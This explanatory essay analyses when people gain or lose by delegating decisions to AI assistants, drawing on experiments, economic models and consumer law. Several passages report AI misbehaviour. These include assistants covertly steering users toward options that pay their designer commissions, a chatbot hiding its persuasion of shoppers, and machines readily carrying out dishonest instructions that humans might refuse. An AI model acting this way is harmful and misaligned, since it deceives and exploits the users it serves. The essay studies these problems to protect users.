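The worst case is when c is 1, because the designer can then steer her every time, and she ends up with 9.5 instead of the 10.5 she would get by reading the terms. If c is lower, she tolerates less steering, and if it is higher, she gives up less by not thinking.

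A liking for control would protect her. If making the choice herself were worth an extra 0.5 to her and c were 1, she would accept a p of at most 0.5, the same limit as for someone who perceives all the steering and does not care about control. But the two errors cancel out only by luck. With an honest assistant she needs no such protection, and her liking for control may keep her from a small gain.

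People may be more suspicious of a seller's assistant than of GPT-4o in an experiment about bets and gifts, so the figure of half or a tenth may be wrong for steering. But when a chatbot hid its attempts to persuade e-book shoppers, they rarely recognised which books it was promoting.

### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. It distinguishes this from using a tool for one step of one's own reasoning, as people do with a calculator. Its three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short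 explanation.

In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They solved 71% of the puzzles where it had the right answer, but only 32% where it had the wrong one. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 80% of the time. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and getting more wrong answers from it did not noticeably lower that confidence.

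Yet across both kinds of puzzle, people who had the assistant solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. Many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. They also had no reason to expect so many errors, since nobody had told them about the hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be rational, because deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that when surrender helps people is still an open question.

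Participants were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the more worrying result for a user who relies on a veto. They rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. If people reject answers at those rates when an assistant errs one time in ten, then out of 100 answers they would accept 8 of the 10 wrong ones and reject between 6 and 7 of the 90 right ones. They would end up with at least 14 errors, compared with 10 if they had accepted everything. At these rates, checking helps only if the assistant errs more than about 27% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people who know that an assistant is usually right may reject fewer of its good answers.

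Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant's wrong answers, and in the first experiment those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate, but their results depended no more on whether the assistant was right. With the limit, people who used the assistant at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles where it was right and 12% of those where it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80% and 20%, so the gap was about 60 points either way.

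Advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. A user who knows that she can't judge plan B can keep plan A or ask someone else. If the assistant's recommendation makes her feel that she can judge plan B, she has less reason to do either.

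These findings need not contradict the control premium, because Shaw and Nave's participants kept the right to decide. They could type any answer, and usually typed the assistant's. People may refuse to hand over a decision formally and still accept nearly everything an adviser proposes. If so, a designer whose users dislike full delegation could get almost the same result by offering recommendations.

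### Does an assistant save time or only feel easier?

People also misjudge how much trouble an assistant saves them. In May 2026, a research team released two studies of GPT-4o on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message.

The larger study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), involved 2,691 people in three experiments. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long tasks would take, while others were randomly assigned to do them alone or with a chatbot. The first group expected the chatbot to save 56 seconds per task. It saved an average of 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it made people 10 seconds slower on the easier tasks.

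Participants predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, so the error came from underestimating how long they would take with AI. They expected 43 seconds, but it took 86. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the answer took another 38.

The work did feel easier with the chatbot. People who used it rated their effort at 1.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who worked alone. The predicted difference was larger. In another of the experiments, people chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. That comparison is less informative, because people may turn to a chatbot for the tasks they find hardest.

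The other study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had 1,237 participants and similar results. The chatbot reduced effort by 0.6 points but saved no time overall. It saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks. One logic puzzle took almost two minutes longer with it because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. The studies share a method and many tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

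Effort counts as well as time, so someone who dislikes arithmetic may be right to use a chatbot that is no faster. She makes a mistake only if the true saving is too small to justify using it. Suppose the phone plan user thinks using her assistant takes 0.3 of effort, but it takes 0.6. If the assistant errs one time in ten and c is 0.8, she expects delegating to leave her 0.65 short of the best result. It actually leaves her 0.95 short, which is 0.15 worse than reading the terms herself. That loss is small, but people can repeat this mistake many times a day.

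People may not notice how often they delegate to AI. Yu and colleagues asked one group whether they would use AI for each task, and the group said yes for 33% of the tasks. Another group, who had a chatbot available, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, but newer ones may not change these results much. In the second study, the model generated an answer in less than three seconds, so users spent nearly all their time typing and reading. An assistant that renews contracts under a standing instruction would avoid most of that work, because the user writes the instruction only once.

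### Do people learn from experience?

Using AI a lot does not seem to correct these errors. In He and colleagues' experiment, frequent users and paying subscribers predicted GPT-4o's choices no better than other people. In the smaller study by Yu and colleagues, frequent users misjudged how much time AI saves as badly as the other participants.

Using a chatbot can make people more likely to use it again, even when working alone would be faster. In the last experiment of the larger study, some participants had to use the chatbot for two tasks and others had to do two tasks alone. All of them then chose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 45% of these tasks, compared with 28% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. Participants made these choices straight after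 the first two tasks, so the effect may not last.

One likely reason is that people who use an assistant do not see what would have happened without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to add up her shopping never finds out how quickly she could have done it herself.

Paying people for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they were right helps more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received both the payment and the feedback rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% among other participants. But they still solved only 46% of the puzzles where it was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no assistant. They solved 63% of all the puzzles where they could consult it, so an assistant that was wrong half the time no longer gave them any advantage. Because the same people received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't show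 which made the difference.

People act on what they believe about an assistant's accuracy, so a user who changes her mind too slowly may keep using a bad one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI system would be right were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. Suppose the phone plan user thinks her assistant errs 10% of the time, and its mistakes should persuade her that the true figure is 40%. If she raises her estimate only halfway, to 25%, she will keep using the assistant, even though she would do better to guess at an error rate of 40%.

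Even a user who learns perfectly needs enough evidence. The user who thinks that p is 0.5 when the assistant always picks plan B expects it to pick plan A for a quarter of her contracts, so she might become suspicious when it never does. But even if p were 0.5, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no plan A in ten contracts, and ten contracts take almost two decades at one every two years. She could learn slightly faster from how often plan B disappoints her, if she can tell a plan worth 6 from one worth 13 after using it.

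## What is lost when someone else chooses?

Even a user who makes none of these mistakes may have a reason to choose her own phone plan. Suppose she knows how often her assistant errs, that nobody steers it, and that it leaves her better off than thinking or guessing would. She might still value making the choice herself, want to stay able to make it, or feel that nobody else can answer for the choice.

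The simplest way to allow for such reasons is to put a number on them. Let m be what she loses by not choosing for herself, in the same unit as c. She should then delegate if

3.5e + d + m < min(1.5, c).

If e is 0.1, d is 0.3 and c is 2, she should delegate as long as m is below 0.85.

### Choosing not to choose

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argues that letting someone else decide is also a choice, so delegating is not necessarily a loss of freedom. Many people would rather leave their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and some would pay a considerable amount for this. They may be busy, find the question painful or confusing, distrust their own judgement, or want to avoid regret (Sunstein, 2014, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*).

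An employer might require someone who does not want to choose a health plan to pick one before starting work, on the grounds that choosing is good for her. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism" because it overrides her preference in order to benefit her. A few countries go further and penalise people who do not vote. For most purposes, Sunstein prefers to ask people whether they want to choose or take the default, though even that question may burden someone who would rather not be asked.

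In the phone plan example, a law that made every customer read the terms, in order to protect their independence, could harm them. If c is 2, a user who reads the terms ends up with 9.5. With an assistant that never errs, she would end up with 11, after subtracting 0.5 for using it. The law would therefore leave her 1.5 worse off.

*Second-Order Agency* (Sunstein, 2024) describes the freedom at stake as the power to decide when to decide, which includes the power to refuse delegation. For a 2014 article, Sunstein surveyed people about "predictive shopping", in which a company uses data on their past choices to buy things for them. Most preferred to choose for themselves, but some did not. This result is consistent with Sunstein's argument, which defends a right to delegate rather than a duty, but it counts against enrolling people in predictive shopping by default. The survey is more than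 a decade old, though, and people who now use assistants every day might answer differently.

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) extends the argument to AI-powered choice engines. John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defended freedom of choice partly because people usually know more about their own lives than any official does. Sunstein thinks a choice engine can respect this freedom while correcting people's mistakes, because people can still reject its recommendations.

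In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to this paper, Brendan McCord accepts that choice engines may get people better results, and regards that as the main danger. McCord distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, the use of one's own judgement to work out what to want. A choice engine recommends what a person would choose if she were well informed and unbiased. Someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and if the engine decides, she may slowly adopt its standards while believing that she is discovering her own. She can still opt out, but she has less and less independent judgement for deciding whether to do so.

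This objection is stronger for some decisions than others. A user who delegates her choice of phone contract can spend the hours she saves on choices she cares about, and nobody can think carefully about every choice. But McCord exposes a weakness in Sunstein's defence. Deciding whether to delegate also takes judgement. If ten years of delegating have worsened her judgement, her decision to continue is weaker evidence of what she wants than her decision to start.

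*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) raises a similar worry about larger decisions, such as those about education, work or migration. It borrows the term "opting" from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Sunstein's co-author on second-order decisions. A person opts when her choice will change her, is partly irreversible and leaves her aware of the paths she has given up. When an AI system helps her decide, she can feel that she chose her path even though she never had a proper chance to test, contest or revise the choice.

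The term m includes part of the value of autonomy. The experiment with shapes showed that some people will pay to keep control, so m is positive for them. If someone dreads the decision, m is negative, and she should delegate even to an assistant that chooses somewhat worse than she would.

McCord's concern does not fit, because it is about the values the user puts into the test. For example, plan B might come with television channels that the user has no use for, which is why it is sometimes worth only 6 to her. If her assistant always picks plan B, she might grow fond of the channels after a few years, so that plan B is worth 11 to her even in the bad case. The assistant then never makes a mistake by her new values and gets her 12 on average, but it gets her only 9.5 by her old values, which is less than she would get by guessing. The test cannot settle which set of values she should use,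 whatever m is.

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) draws on an argument by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin to describe how a film service could change a viewer's tastes. If she only half enjoys a recommended film, the service can predict her tastes better next time, or it can keep recommending similar films until she likes them. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more. Friends and advertisements also change people's tastes, often for the better, but a designer that earns a commission on one option has a reason to shift people's tastes toward that option.

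An assistant might aim at the user's well-being and give due weight to her control over her own choices, but it would then be taking over the judgement of how much control is good for her. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) calls this approach tempting but sees pitfalls in it, and compares it to nudging, which raised many of the same problems on a smaller scale.

### Losing the skill

Sunstein accepts that learning and developing one's own preferences can be good reasons to make people choose. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use. If he is right, c is not fixed. A user who delegates every contract will find the next one harder to read, and so will rationally accept more steering.

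Suppose that reading the terms takes an effort of 0.5 today, and that each contract she delegates makes the next one 10% harder to read (the 10% is an invented figure). The designer has no rival and steers her choices as much as she will tolerate.

| Contracts delegated so far | c | Highest p she will accept | What she gets at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 10.8 |
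| 8 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 10.0 |

After twelve contracts, she no longer does better than she would by guessing. She never made a mistake about the contract in front of her, because at each limit delegating was as good as reading the terms.

A user who looks ahead would behave differently. Suppose there are two contracts, and delegating the first doubles c from 0.5 to 1. If she reads the first contract herself, she gets 11 from each, because the designer can still steer her only a little on the second. If she delegates the first at the usual limit, she gets 11 and then 10.5. Even if the assistant never steered her on the first contract, she would get 11.5 and then 10.5, the same total as if she had read it herself. So m is 0.5 here, which cancels the whole benefit of delegating.

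The loss of skill can therefore also count against delegating in the test, but how much it counts depends on what happens later. If she will always have an honest assistant, she loses almost nothing by forgetting how to compare contracts. The skill protects her if the designer raises its fee, starts to steer her choices, or closes down. McCord makes a related point about trust, that manipulative choice engines exploit the habit of deferring to good ones.

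There is some evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. Another 2025 study, by Fernandes and colleagues, found that people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately.

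Neither result is about shopping, and the first is better evidence that delegating stops people from learning a skill than that it erodes a skill they already have. An adult who has compared contracts for twenty years may keep most of her ability, but someone who gets an assistant at sixteen may never develop it, and would start near the bottom of the table. McCord also expects the effects to be unequal. People with strong habits of deliberation would use a choice engine for information and still judge for themselves, while others would let it judge for them.

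People also find out what they like by choosing. A user who compares plans may discover that she hardly uses any data. If c is 2, reading the terms leaves her 0.5 worse off on this contract than guessing would. But if what she learns is worth 0.2 on each of the next ten contracts, she ends up 1.5 ahead. That is more than the 0.85 she would gain on this contract from an assistant that errs one time in ten.

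A film viewer also needs experience to judge how much searching is worthwhile. Villiger suggests that she vary the time she spends looking for something better than the top recommendation. If she usually comes back to it, she can stop searching. A viewer who has always accepted the first suggestion has no such evidence. Her viewing history also gives the service little evidence of her tastes, since it records what the service picked.

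### When no option is better

The argument for delegating assumes that the options have values for the user, even if she does not know what those values are. Villiger asks how far AI can help when the options have no such values. To set aside the defects of real systems, Villiger assumes that the AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

Villiger calls a choice easy when the person could in principle rank the options herself. AI can then save her time, find options she had overlooked and improve her estimates, as a weather app does for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Predicting what she wants gets harder when the options are unlike each other. A service with plenty of data on which films she prefers has little evidence about whether she would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom.

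Some choices stay hard even when the person choosing has all the information. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher may find that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that such options are "on a par". They are similarly important but offer different kinds of value, such as helping people and pursuing truth.

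Chang says a person can then drift into one option without really endorsing it, or commit to it by making some feature of it her own reason for choosing. If she drifts, an AI system is as useful as a coin toss. Villiger thinks it can help her commit by asking questions, or by producing a sentence in which she recognises a reason she wants to adopt. It would be a mistake to ask ChatGPT which career to choose and do whatever it recommends, because the reason has to become hers.

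An assistant may not notice that two options are on a par. If tennis and football are on a par for someone, she may commit to tennis and keep playing it, as she would if she had always preferred it. Or she may drift, playing one this week and the other the next, as she would if she were indifferent. An assistant that learns only from such behaviour may therefore settle a question that she should have settled herself. Villiger suggests programming assistants to flag choices in which the values differ in kind and neither clearly outweighs the other.

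When two careers are on a par, neither is a mistake, so an assistant cannot improve on a guess. The delegation test therefore implies, strangely, that someone choosing between them should toss a coin. She could try to correct this by adding a value for committing to one, but she has no such value to add beforehand, because the reasons that would favor one career do not exist until she commits.

Some philosophers deny that parity exists. They think hard choices are hard only because people lack information, or because words like "better" are vague. If the problem is missing information, a good enough assistant might solve it. But a user who cannot tell which explanation is right has little reason to let an assistant choose her career on the assumption that one option must be better.

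Villiger is more pessimistic about choices that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative. A person can't know what having a child is like for her until she has one, and having one may also change her values. An AI system could gather reports from thousands of parents, but Villiger doubts that it could work out from them how much she would value parenthood. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so if parenthood is worth 13 to someone else, she can't use that number unless she can match two points on their scales. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and liking something is only part of valuing it.

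Even with a woman's personal data, an assistant would need evidence from other people to predict whether she would enjoy parenthood. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a program that would predict what incapacitated patients want, partly from their own emails and posts. A similar program might count the baby videos that a woman watches. That count is informative only if people who watch more of these videos tend to enjoy parenthood more, which has to be learned from other people. The program might also find a pattern in her own life, such as enjoying whatever she writes about warmly, but that pattern would not be about parenthood.

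Villiger's conclusion that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational seems too strong. People often learn something useful from what happened to others like them, and a forecast can be accurate without being based on the person's own values. Villiger replies that even an accurate forecast would leave open how much weight the person should give to her present values and how much to her later ones. But she needs to weigh them only if they support different choices about, say, having a child. In that case, she has to decide what she ought to care about, and she can't do that by adding another drawback to the test.

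### Handing over responsibility

A phone contract mostly affects the person who signs it. When a choice affects other people, the person who makes it may also have to answer for it, and delegating can be a way to avoid having to.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 each to divide between themselves and a stranger. They could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of people did it, and they gave significantly less than those who didn't. People with a more generous disposition were significantly more likely to involve the AI, which suggests that users were looking for relief from guilt, not that they were more selfish to begin with. Those who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

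Delegating can also lead to dishonesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. The work comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025). People asked for more cheating when they did not have to spell it out, for instance when they could give the machine a broad goal or examples to learn from. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that this happened whether people chose to delegate or had to.

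*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, notes that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, where a human agent might have refused. A user who tells her assistant to get the cheapest car insurance it can, without asking how, may end up with a policy based on false mileage even though she never lied.

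Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether people also delegate a moral choice when they have no money of their own at stake. The 5,639 participants in their two studies faced a choice between two donations to charity. The preselected option was $5 for a mosquito net, which would protect one child, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten, except in a version where the choice was hypothetical. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some only to an AI system and others only to another participant. Those who delegated never learned the result.

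| | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study (800 people, mostly students) | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second study (German and US samples) | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donations only | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, hypothetical donations only | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Earlier research had found people reluctant to let machines make moral decisions, but much of it asked them to judge hypothetical cases. In this study, the AI became more popular and the human delegate less popular when the donation was real. Participants who found the decision very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate as those who found it very easy.

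In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said it would decide better. Only one of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason, while 12 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. The researchers had not told participants how the AI worked, so people had no evidence that it would choose better than a person. The researchers had trained it to imitate participants who made the choice themselves.

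Hüholt and Szech suspect that people talk themselves into trusting the AI so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. When people could delegate to the AI, they rated its ability to make such decisions 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The difference is in the direction they predicted but small, and people may think harder about what an AI can do when they are about to rely on it. In the second study, those who delegated felt less responsible, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the drop was larger when the delegate was the AI. Feeling less responsible could be the effect of delegating or the reason for it.

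The user can count her own relief in the test. If delegating spares her guilt worth 0.5, then m is −0.5. With c at 2, she should now delegate even if the assistant's mistakes and the effort of using it add up to 1.9, although her own guess would lose only 1.5. The relief may justify the extra loss when she is choosing for herself, but the result is disturbing when she gets the relief and a stranger bears the loss from the mistakes.

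She could also add the stranger's losses to the left side, but the test would then measure what is best for everyone affected rather than for her alone, and it would still leave out who has to answer for the choice. In a 2024 study by Freisinger and Schneider, which Hüholt and Szech describe, people imagined a decision about layoffs. In interviews, those who wanted to leave it to an AI mainly wanted to carry less of the responsibility, while people who might lose their jobs preferred a human to decide. An employee may want her manager to face her and explain the decision, and choosing a more accurate assistant does not give her that.

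## Which limits and rules keep the gain with the user?

A user can let an assistant choose within limits, rather than giving it full discretion or none. In 1984 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed delegation as a decision about which actions to permit. The person who delegates chooses a set of allowed actions, and the expert takes whichever one they prefer. A good set lets the expert use their knowledge but rules out the choices where the expert's own interests do the most damage.

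### Capping what the assistant may buy

Limits are easiest to analyse when the decision is about an amount, such as how much mobile data to buy. Suppose the best amount for the user is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 gigabytes a month. Let ω be that amount rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose her loss from any other amount on this scale is the square of its difference from ω. The assistant has access to ω, but its designer earns more from bigger plans, so it always aims for ω + b, where b is positive.

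If she guesses, her best choice is 0.5, which loses her 1/12 on average. An assistant with full discretion buys ω + b, and she loses b². If she caps it at k, it buys ω + b or k, whichever is smaller, and her average loss is

b²(k − b) + (b³ + (1 − k)³)/3.

The first term comes from needs below k − b, where the cap makes no difference, and the rest comes from higher needs. If b is at most 1/2, the best cap is k = 1 − b, which reduces her loss to b² − (4/3)b³.

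With b at 0.2, the assistant buys 20 gigabytes too much. Her loss is then 0.083 if she guesses, 0.040 if she delegates fully, and 0.029 if she delegates with a cap of 80 gigabytes. The cap changes the purchase only when she needs more than 60 gigabytes, and it never leaves her further from the right amount than full delegation would. For example, she gets 80 instead of 90 if she needs 70, and 15 too little instead of 20 too much if she needs 95.

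She can benefit from a cap without knowing b exactly. In this example, any cap between 60 and 120 gigabytes is better than none. Even if she suspects no bias and only forbids the assistant to buy more than 100 gigabytes, the most she could need, her loss falls to 0.035. If she suspects a bias of 20 gigabytes but can't tell in which direction, she can set a minimum of 20 gigabytes as well as the cap of 80. Her loss is then 0.029 in either case.

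She might expect to do better still by asking the assistant how much she needs and then buying it herself. In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein showed that this can be a mistake. If she subtracts 20 gigabytes from every figure she hears, a designer who wants to sell more can have the assistant add another 20, and so on, until she can't believe exact figures at all. The most she can reliably learn in this example is whether she needs more or less than 10 gigabytes, so she buys 55 or 5. When she needs exactly 10, the assistant would like to sell her 30, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by misleading her. Here is her average loss from each way of deciding:

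| b | Guessing | Taking advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.3 or 0.4, full delegation is worse than guessing, but delegation with a cap is better. Advice has low value here because the assistant shapes its answers to get the sale. If it reported its honest estimate, the user would do best to ask for it, but a user who suspects hidden steering can't rely on the assistant to be honest.

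A cap on an amount does nothing about steering between options of the same size. If plans A and B have the same price and the same data allowance, no cap will stop an assistant from choosing plan B for the commission. The user can instead limit how bad the worst permitted choice is. Suppose she forbids contracts that last more than a month. If plan B doesn't suit her, she can soon leave it, so it is worth 9 to her instead of 6. Steering with probability p then loses her 0.5p on average, a quarter of what it did before. (Plan B also becomes the better guess, at an average of 11, so she has less need of an assistant.)

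### Spending limits and purchase confirmation

Two simpler controls are a spending limit and a request for confirmation before a purchase. The user sets the limit once but has to respond to every request.

Suppose an assistant makes 90 purchases a year at $20 each and ten at $400 each. In one purchase out of ten, it steers the user towards an option that wastes a fifth of the price. She can always detect this with a proper check, which takes effort worth $3. Making a $400 purchase herself takes effort worth $20.

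| Rule | Loss from steering | Effort | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $116 | $0 | $116 |
| Confirm every purchase | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Spending limit of $150; she makes larger purchases herself | $36 | $200 | $236 |
| Confirm only purchases above $150 | $36 | $30 | $66 |

If the user checks every purchase, the effort outweighs the money she would have lost to steering. A check is worthwhile only if the loss from steering, 2% of the price, is more than the $3 her effort is worth, so she should have the assistant ask for her confirmation only on purchases above $150.

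In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows less than a subordinate will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes. Similarly, a user who saves effort by approving purchases without reading them keeps formal authority but gives the assistant real authority. Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates try harder to find good projects when their managers rarely overrule them. This advantage matters less with software, which works the same way however often the user rejects its picks.

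A designer who knows the threshold can also have the assistant steer only the purchases below it. If the assistant steered all 90 small purchases, the user would lose $360 a year and never see a request for confirmation. She can guard against this by checking one small purchase in ten at random, which takes effort worth $27 a year. If the assistant steered every small purchase, she would find it in all nine checks. If it steered one in ten, she would have a 61% chance of catching at least one in a year, though she might take a single case for an honest mistake.

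It also matters who writes the confirmation message. If the assistant writes it, it can describe a steered purchase attractively or leave out the alternatives. A message from the user's bank would be harder to manipulate, but it would normally show only the seller and the price, so the user could catch an overpriced flight but not the wrong phone plan.

### The degrees of autonomy that providers sell

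A user can set these limits only if her assistant has the controls for them, and companies decide which controls to offer. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a provider that sells a range of AI products. Each product has a price, a cap on how much of a task the AI may carry out, and an interface. Richer interfaces include permission settings, activity logs and approval controls, and also reduce the AI's errors.

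A user who does a task herself gets a payoff of 1. If she delegates it, she gets x minus the expected loss from the AI's errors. Her readiness to delegate is x, which is always above 1. It is higher if she can specify tasks well or has much to gain from the time saved. The AI has access to its own reliability on the task, but she doesn't. It can only decline the work or offer to do it.

The AI's aims differ slightly from hers because it values getting the work done but ignores the payoff of 1 she would get by keeping the work. It therefore offers to go ahead whenever the expected loss is below x, but she would want it to do so only when the expected loss is below x − 1. If x is 3, they disagree about any task with an expected loss between 2 and 3.

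Caro-Burnett points out that a richer interface can make an AI willing to take on work that the user would rather keep. In an example with numbers that are not from the paper, the expected loss is 1, 2.5 or 4, with equal chance, and the AI offers to do the task in the first two cases. The user can't tell those cases apart, but delegating gets her 1.25 on average when the AI offers, so she accepts. Over all three cases she averages 1.17. An interface that cuts errors by 20% raises her average to 1.4. With a richer one that cuts errors by 30%, the AI also offers to do the task it does worst, and her average drops to 1.25.

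The main result is that, under certain assumptions about how readiness and reliability vary, the provider makes the most profit by increasing autonomy and interface richness together. The readiest users buy the most of both, and the least ready may buy nothing beyond a basic assistant. Caro-Burnett also scored 35 AI products and deployments from May 2026 with ChatGPT's help. The correlation between autonomy and interface richness was 0.55 overall and 0.90 among 14 general-purpose commercial products. This is weak evidence, because Caro-Burnett chose the examples to illustrate variety rather than to represent the market.

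The result is good for users in one respect, since it means that the most autonomous products tend to come with the best supervision tools. But the provider chooses which products to offer for its own profit, so a user who wants detailed logs without much autonomy may not be able to buy them. The provider in the model also earns money only from the price, whereas one that earned commissions would have a reason to leave out the controls that reveal steering.

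### Payment, competition and disclosure

Rules about payment are meant to remove the designer's reason to steer users. An open fee alone does not remove it, because a designer can charge the fee and still earn more by secretly steering users toward options that pay commissions.

A stricter rule would make designers pass every commission on to the user. In the phone plan example, an honest designer could then raise its fee from 1.5 to 2 and earn as much as before, because the user would get back an average of 0.5 in commissions. The designer would earn nothing extra by steering the user. The UK went further with human advisers and banned commission on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012. The drawback is that some people will not pay an open fee, even if they used to lose more to hidden commissions.

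A designer can still avoid these rules if the seller pays it in another form, such as a marketing contract or a share of the company. A ban on commissions also does not affect a designer that steers users towards its own products, because the designer earns the profit on the sale directly.

Competition reduces hidden steering only if somebody measures how often each assistant steers users and publishes the results. Users must also be able to switch assistants, which depends partly on whether sellers give outside assistants access.

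Disclosures differ in how much they help the user. A notice that the designer "may earn a commission" is equally true of an assistant that never steers and one that always does. A message that the designer earns $30 on plan B and nothing on plan A shows her which picks to check, but she still has to check them. In an earlier experiment, "Sponsored" labels barely reduced a chatbot's success in selling people sponsored books. If she delegates the choice fully, she may never see the label, and disclosure is then more useful to a regulator or a consumer organisation, which can compare thousands of picks with the commissions on them. Disclosure works only if the designer truthfully reports the payments it receives.

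### Duties of loyalty

The law deals with a similar problem when people hire lawyers, trustees or investment advisers. These professionals owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which broadly means they may not use their position for their own profit without the client's informed consent. A duty of this kind would cover any form of steering, including towards the designer's own products.

A rule against steering would deter designers only if they expected to be caught. In the phone plan example, each steered contract earns the designer 1 and loses the user 4. If the designer only has to compensate the users who find out, steering is still profitable when fewer than one in four do. If users discover one steered contract in fifty, the designer would have to pay more than 50 for each discovered contract to make steering unprofitable.

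A duty of loyalty has already applied to automated advice. In June 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that three Charles Schwab subsidiaries would pay $187 million to settle charges about their automated investment adviser. Schwab had advertised it as free of advisory and hidden fees. But the adviser kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab lent out at a profit. According to the commission, Schwab's own data showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions, for the same risk. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case shows that a regulator can find hidden conflicts of interest in software. But the commission had the power to inspect Schwab's records, and the settlement came more than three years after the period it covered.

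Courts do not impose a duty of loyalty on everyone who helps with a purchase. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers did not owe them this duty, even though lenders paid the dealers commission. The court reasoned that the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won on other grounds, partly because the undisclosed commission came to 55% of the total charge for credit. By the court's reasoning on loyalty, a shop that offers its own assistant may owe users less than an independent provider that promises to act for them.

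As of December 2026, the main general protections in the EU, the UK and the US are these:

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden payments | The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that hide paid rankings | The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading omissions, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices |
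| Commission on investment advice | Advisers who call themselves independent may not keep it | Advisers to private investors may not take it on new products | Advisers may take it if they disclose the conflict and meet their other duties |
| Cancelling an online purchase | 14 days for most goods and services | 14 days for most goods and services | No general right |

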